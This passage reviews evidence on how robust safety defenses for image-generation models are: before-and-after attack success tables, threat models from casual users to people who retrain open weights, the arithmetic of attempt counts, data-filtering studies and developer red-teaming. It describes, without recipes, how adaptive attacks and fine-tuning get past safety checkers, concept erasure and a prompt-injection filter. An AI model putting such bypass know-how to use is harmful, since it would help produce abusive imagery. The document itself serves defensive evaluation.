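In the table, "before" is the result of an ordinary request, a replayed prompt or an earlier attack, and "after" is the result once the attacker adapted to the defense. The figures are the share of images the classifier labeled correctly for the two classifier defenses, and the share of attempts that succeeded for the others.

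| Defense | Where it acts | Attacker's access | What the attack targeted | Before | After | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Classifier's input | Weights | The missing gradient | 50% correct | 0% correct | Athalye and colleagues |
| DiffPure | Classifier's input | Weights | The whole purification process | 70.64% correct | 48.05% correct | Kassis and colleagues |
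| Stable Diffusion safety checker | Finished image | Queries only | The filter's decision | 43% | 100% | *Mirage* |
| Negative prompt | Guidance | Weights, unchanged | The guidance | 28.6% | 76.2% | Pham and colleagues |
| SLD-Medium | Guidance | Weights, unchanged | The guidance | 23.0% | 79.5% | Pham and colleagues |
| SAFREE | Text embedding and internal features | None needed | Nothing specific to SAFREE | 11.4% or 77% | Not tested | Yoon and colleagues (11.4%), Huang and colleagues (77%) |
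| SafeGuider | Prompt | Weights | The recognizer | 0.46% | 1.84% | Its developers |
| PromptSafe | Text embedding | Weights | The toxicity gate | 6.25% | 11.00% | Its developers, Jing and colleagues |
| AEGIS | Attention heads | Weights | The selected heads | 1% to 9% | Near zero | Its developers, Huang and colleagues |
| PIGuard, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text that an agent reads | Queries, with the filter's score | The filter's score | 0% | 71% | Nasr and colleagues |
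| ESD | Weights | Weights, unchanged | A word's embedding | 0.2% | 60.1% | Pham and colleagues |
| STEREO | Weights | Weights, unchanged | A word's embedding | 0.0% | 6.3% | Lu and colleagues |

Access, detectors and test cases differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. Still, who ran the test seems to matter. Outsiders usually raised the attacker's success rate a great deal, while developers who attacked their own image defenses changed it by a few points or not at all. Developers have little reason to keep going after an attack fails, and outsiders tend to pick defenses they expect to break and to publish when they succeed. STEREO is the exception, because the attacker's success rate stayed low even in an outside test, though that test used a familiar kind of attack.

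### Four people and what they can do

Suppose again that a developer wants a released model never to draw otters. Someone who asks for a riverbank at dawn and gets an otter is an accidental user, not an attacker. This user keeps the default settings and makes one request at a time, so every defense still applies if the app's builder left it on. Testing for this user calls for ordinary prompts, and an adaptive attack is unnecessary. The tester still has to define "ordinary". *No Safe Dose* found that about 1% of pictures from 1,000 harmless prompts were unsafe, roughly the classifier's own error rate, but I2P's prompts, which also came from ordinary users, set off detectors far more often.

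A determined user of a hosted service who wants the otter can only type prompts, upload pictures or, on some sites, upload embeddings. Prices, account limits and bans restrict how many times they can try. They face all of the host's defenses, which the host can change overnight. If the hosted model is also open-weight, they can download a copy and practice on it. Black Forest Labs (2025), which makes the FLUX image models, announced that people could run FLUX.2 dev on their own graphics cards or through seven other companies' services. An attacker on one of those services has white-box access to the model but only black-box access to any filters the host has added.

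Someone running the weights locally has the same goal, full access and as many tries as their hardware allows. They can leave out any separate safeguard, so the only protections that still apply are those the developer built into the weights by choosing the training data or editing the finished model.

The fourth person retrains the model on pictures of otters and uploads the altered copy. This takes example pictures, some skill and computing time, but it only has to be done once. Nothing in the original model reliably protects against the copy, so the remaining defenses are hosting rules, takedown requests and the law. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain of this kind for sexual deepfakes, in which a few developers and distribution platforms supply many more modifiers, apps and users. A local user with no technical skill can therefore get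 a retrained model by downloading one.

Some people who modify a model mean no harm, but their fine-tuning can still undo safety edits. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) examined models that developers had edited to remove unsafe content. In one comparison, 12 of the 43 images that counted as safe after the edit no longer did after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made the safety filter miss more cases that should have triggered it. The study found a similar pattern with FLUX.

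### Having the weights without changing them

Pham and colleagues gave their attacker the weights but did not let the attacker change them. This restriction makes little sense for someone at a home computer, since anyone who can read the file there can also change it. It also does not limit the attacker to fast methods. Fine-tuning can bring back an erased object in minutes, while the original version of textual inversion, which the restriction allows, took hours.

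The assumption does fit an attacker who uses a hosted copy of an open-weight model, because the attacker can't change the host's weights. It is also useful in experiments on what a model already contains. But results from this setting don't support a developer's claim that releasing the weights is safe. If an attack succeeds under the restriction, a less restricted attacker can do at least as well, but a failed attack doesn't show whether retraining the model would work.

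The notation in Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, makes the restriction explicit. They describe an attacker by a method $T$ for altering the model, a way $P$ of choosing prompts and a way $Z$ of choosing the starting noise. For someone who leaves the model alone, $T$ is the function that changes nothing. The defense succeeds against a given attacker if

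$$t_1 + t_2\, Q_\alpha \ge t_{\max},$$

where $t_1$ is the time needed to alter the model, $t_2$ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and $Q_\alpha$ is the number of tries that gives the attacker a chance of at least $\alpha$. The developer chooses $t_{\max}$, for example 20 years. Pham and colleagues' rule removes $t_1$ from the calculation. For an open-weight model, Creţu and colleagues want $t_1$ to come close to the effort of training a model from scratch. For a closed one, they want $Q_\alpha$ to be very large.

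### What a 2% success rate means after 100 tries

At 2% per independent try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. If $r$ is the chance per try, the number of tries needed for a chance $\alpha$ of at least one success is

$$Q_\alpha = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-r)} \right\rceil .$$

The next table uses $\alpha = 95\%$ and a time of 3.99 seconds per picture, which Huang and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with AEGIS running on a high-end consumer graphics card.

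| Success per try | Chance in 100 tries | Tries for a 95% chance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 14 | 1 minute |
| 2% | 87% | 149 | 10 minutes |
| 0.2% | 18% | 1,497 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.02% | 2% | 14,978 | 17 hours |

A defense that cuts an attack's success rate from 20% to 2% per try may help a lot on a website. If the site closes an account after five tries, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once falls from 67% to 10%, though using ten accounts raises it to 64%. An attacker running the model at home has no limit on tries, so the same defense only delays them by nine minutes.

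To last 20 years at this speed, a defense would have to limit the attacker to about one success in 50 million tries. No ordinary test can measure a rate that low. If a tester makes 1,000 pictures and none is forbidden, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, and at that rate an attacker would probably succeed within about an hour.

Real attempts are not fully independent, because some prompts work far more often than others. This dependence mostly protects against people who don't vary their prompts. The formula can also overstate the defense's strength, because an attacker who learns from failures does better on later attempts.

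### Arguments about where protection should come from

The argument for testing against full access is that a developer can't withdraw every copy of a model when someone finds a vulnerability after release, as Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges. Once one person retrains the model successfully, everyone else can download the result. But almost every defense fails this standard, so a pass or fail result doesn't help a developer choose between them.

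Measuring how much retraining an attack takes would be more informative. Kamachee and colleagues cite a method whose edited models resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit images and could still learn from harmless ones. For comparison, *No Safe Dose* used 100,000 steps to train each of its models from scratch. The setups differ, but by this rough measure the method falls far short of the goal Creţu and colleagues set.

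Other researchers put more weight on accidents and casual misuse. Most people who make pictures never retrain a model, and small obstacles may be enough to stop them. Kamachee and colleagues support this view with the history of faked photographs. Long before 2022, people could make convincing fakes with editing software, but it took time and skill. Abuse rose steeply once image generators removed both obstacles. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Those reports cover several kinds of exploitation, and some of the growth may come from greater awareness, so they don't measure the effect of image models alone. The historical argument is still persuasive, but obstacles stop working when somebody packages a way around them, which is how the small obstacles of 2022 disappeared.

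Controls on hosting and distribution are meant to stop that packaging. The best argument for them is that few companies are involved. In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users then archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests, according to press reports cited by Kamachee and colleagues. A ban on one site can therefore move the files elsewhere, although people have to work harder to find them.

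Hosting a model without releasing its weights doesn't guarantee control either. In late December 2025, people used the image-editing feature of xAI's Grok, a closed-weight system, to make up to 7,751 sexualized images an hour. But the operator of a closed system can change it for all users at once.

### Filtering the training data

A model trained without images of otters should be worse at drawing them, and a user can't switch this protection off. Rando and colleagues argued in 2022 that carefully selecting training data was probably much more effective than any output filter.

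*No Safe Dose* provides the most controlled evidence. It trained the same kind of image model several times, changing only the mix and number of training images. Each model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to produce something unsafe. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 26.4% of the generated images were too. That share fell to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, and to 16.6% when training excluded every image that one classifier flagged. The filtered model's images were about as good as the other models'.

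The proportion of unsafe pictures in the dataset mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, 20.6% of the output was unsafe when the dataset had 7.94 million pictures, and 26.2% when it had 1 million. A developer with a huge dataset therefore doesn't have to reduce the number of unsafe pictures to that of a small dataset.

Removing every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, in case the original classifier had missed some unsafe ones, lowered the remaining 16.6% only to 13.6%. The training pictures were all AI-generated, so the researchers also tested 1.5 million real photographs and other web images, and training on these raised the rate to 23.1%. They conclude that the model can combine harmless parts into something unsafe, much as a model might build an otter from beavers and seals. A text encoder trained to avoid unsafe meanings reduced the rate from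 16.6% to 9.6%.

All of these models were tested on a fixed list of prompts. *No Safe Dose* calls the unsafe prompts "adversarial", but nobody optimized them against the filtered models, so the results don't show how much longer an adaptive search would take.

Stable Diffusion's history suggests that filtering also changes what people do with a model. Its developers filtered out adult content for version 2. They appear to have relaxed the filter for SDXL, though they don't say so in its technical report. Kamachee and colleagues counted the altered models on Civitai tagged for explicit content and found 37,075 based on version 1, 186 on version 2 and 19,015 on SDXL.

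Part of this apparent 200-fold effect reflects version 2's general unpopularity. The ratio of altered models with the tag to those without it was 0.49 for version 1, 0.20 for version 2 and 0.69 for SDXL. By that measure, explicit use fell by a factor of about 2.5 from version 1 to version 2. This may understate the effect, since some people abandoned version 2 because of the filter. But users also complained that version 2 was worse at artists' styles and famous faces, so the filter can't account for all of the drop.

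Combining concepts is an especially serious problem for child sexual abuse material, because a model that has learned about children and about adult sexual content from separate pictures may be able to put the two together. The child-safety organization Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested whether this would work, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless and legal substitute for the forbidden combination.

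The researchers first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in training data. The best one found 94% of the pictures with children but also flagged 35% of the others. It would still miss millions of pictures with children in a dataset of billions. They then trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets and asked people to judge the output. Filtering made the combination significantly harder to produce, but 12 tries were still enough for a 95% chance of producing it. After fine-tuning, the filtered models needed at most one more try than the unfiltered ones. With one dataset, filtering also made the model worse at drawing playgrounds.

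Creţu and colleagues simulated perfect filtering of training data using Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon from 2022 that did not exist when Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 results showed it wearing glasses, a combination that required the model to generalize beyond those pictures.

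They conclude that current filters for pictures of children offer limited protection for closed models and none for open ones. Filters don't protect an open model from someone who retrains it, but the Sprigatito test also shows that a perfect filter can stop a local user who doesn't. Kamachee and colleagues cite the same study and still recommend filtering, because it forces people to fine-tune the model before they can misuse it. The two teams agree on the facts but disagree about how much that extra step helps, which depends on how easily a local user can download someone else's fine-tuned copy.

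Even harmless fine-tuning reduces the benefit of starting with less unsafe data. *No Safe Dose* fine-tuned its cleanest model on attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe, and the model's unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It was still safer than the models that had started with more unsafe data, but by a smaller margin than before.

### What developers test and what their licenses require

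Black Forest Labs describes its attackers in more detail than most developers of open-weight models. For FLUX.2, it hired an outside company, Cinder, to test five models with nearly 4,000 prompts. Some were direct requests for forbidden pictures. Others disguised the request by placing it in a harmless setting, scrambling the words, describing something that looks similar or trying to build the picture from harmless parts. For models that edit pictures, the attacks also used uploaded images. Human reviewers judged the results. Black Forest Labs reports that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other leading open-weight models, and that safety training had removed 77% to 98% of the vulnerabilities found in earlier versions.

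These tests cover the determined user of a hosted service fairly well, but the published results give each model's failure rate only relative to the worst model in the comparison, so a reader can't calculate how many tries an attacker would need. Black Forest Labs also saw Cinder's results while it was still adjusting its own models, an advantage the other developers didn't have. If the same prompts guided those adjustments, the comparison would favor FLUX.2. An earlier model went through a similar process, and NVIDIA's model card, *black forest labs flux 1 kontext dev*, mentions outside tests of 21 intermediate versions.

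The company says its evaluation could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning. It expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power someone needs to modify the model, but gives no figure for any of them.

Other developers publish less. Kamachee and colleagues read the release documents of ten popular open-weight video models and wrote to all ten developers. None reported testing a model after fine-tuning, and none described safety training or a staged release. Only one technical report covered tests for sexual content, and only one mentioned filtering explicit training data, in a single sentence. People still used the model whose report mentioned filtering disproportionately for explicit videos. The researchers read only English documents and only one developer replied, so some developers may have done more than they reported.

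Licenses can shift part of the work of filtering to the user. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-klein-9B / LICENSE.md* lists content filters among its conditions for using or sharing the model and altered versions of it. The page Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* requires people to share their contact information and agree to a noncommercial license before they download a larger model. The smaller FLUX.2 klein 4B comes under Apache 2.0, a general software license that doesn't require filtering, though NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b* advises users to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls. This model is one of the small models that Black Forest Labs expects people to run locally most often, but the company also found the fewest vulnerabilities in those models.

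A developer can enforce a license against an identifiable business. Black Forest Labs says that it sends takedown requests to websites and companies that misuse its models. A license has little force against an anonymous person at home, and Kamachee and colleagues call such license terms effectively unenforceable for open-weight models.

Official advice seems to have influenced data filtering most clearly. Creţu and colleagues link it to a 2024 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and to the European Commission's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Black Forest Labs says its safeguards draw on best practices from the same US institute and from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, but doesn't say which safeguard follows which recommendation. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the recommendations from Thorn and All Tech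 Is Human.

A promise to filter training data can mean very different things. Creţu and colleagues found no agreed definition of data filtering in public policy or research. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) says that the company takes steps to filter harmful and illegal content, but that statement gives no measure of how much gets through.

### What a robustness claim should state

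A reader needs the following information to judge whether a defense is robust:

- The output that the defense should prevent, and the detector, threshold or human reviewers that decide whether a picture contains it.
- The person it should stop, and whether that person can submit embeddings, choose another sampler or retrain the weights.
- The exact version of the model, the defenses that were running, and which of them a user can leave out.
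- What the attacker knew, and whether the attack searched through the whole defended process for a forbidden picture or only tried to fool one component.
- The attacker's budget in queries, optimization steps, restarts, retraining steps, example pictures and money.
- The success rate per try and over the full budget, with the number of test cases and the margin of error.
- The same attack's success against the undefended model and against a defense already known to be weak.
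- The effect on ordinary pictures, and how many "blocked" attempts produced noise or lost the requested subject.
- Who ran the attacks, and whether the developers saw the results before they finished the defense.
- The attacks that nobody has tried, and where to report one that works.

For the otter filter, a claim of this kind might cover a website visitor who can type prompts but not upload embeddings, has read the filter's code, and gets 200 tries. Outside testers played this visitor 100 times and got a recognizable otter three times, compared with 96 times on the undefended model. The claim would explicitly exclude anyone who downloads the weights.
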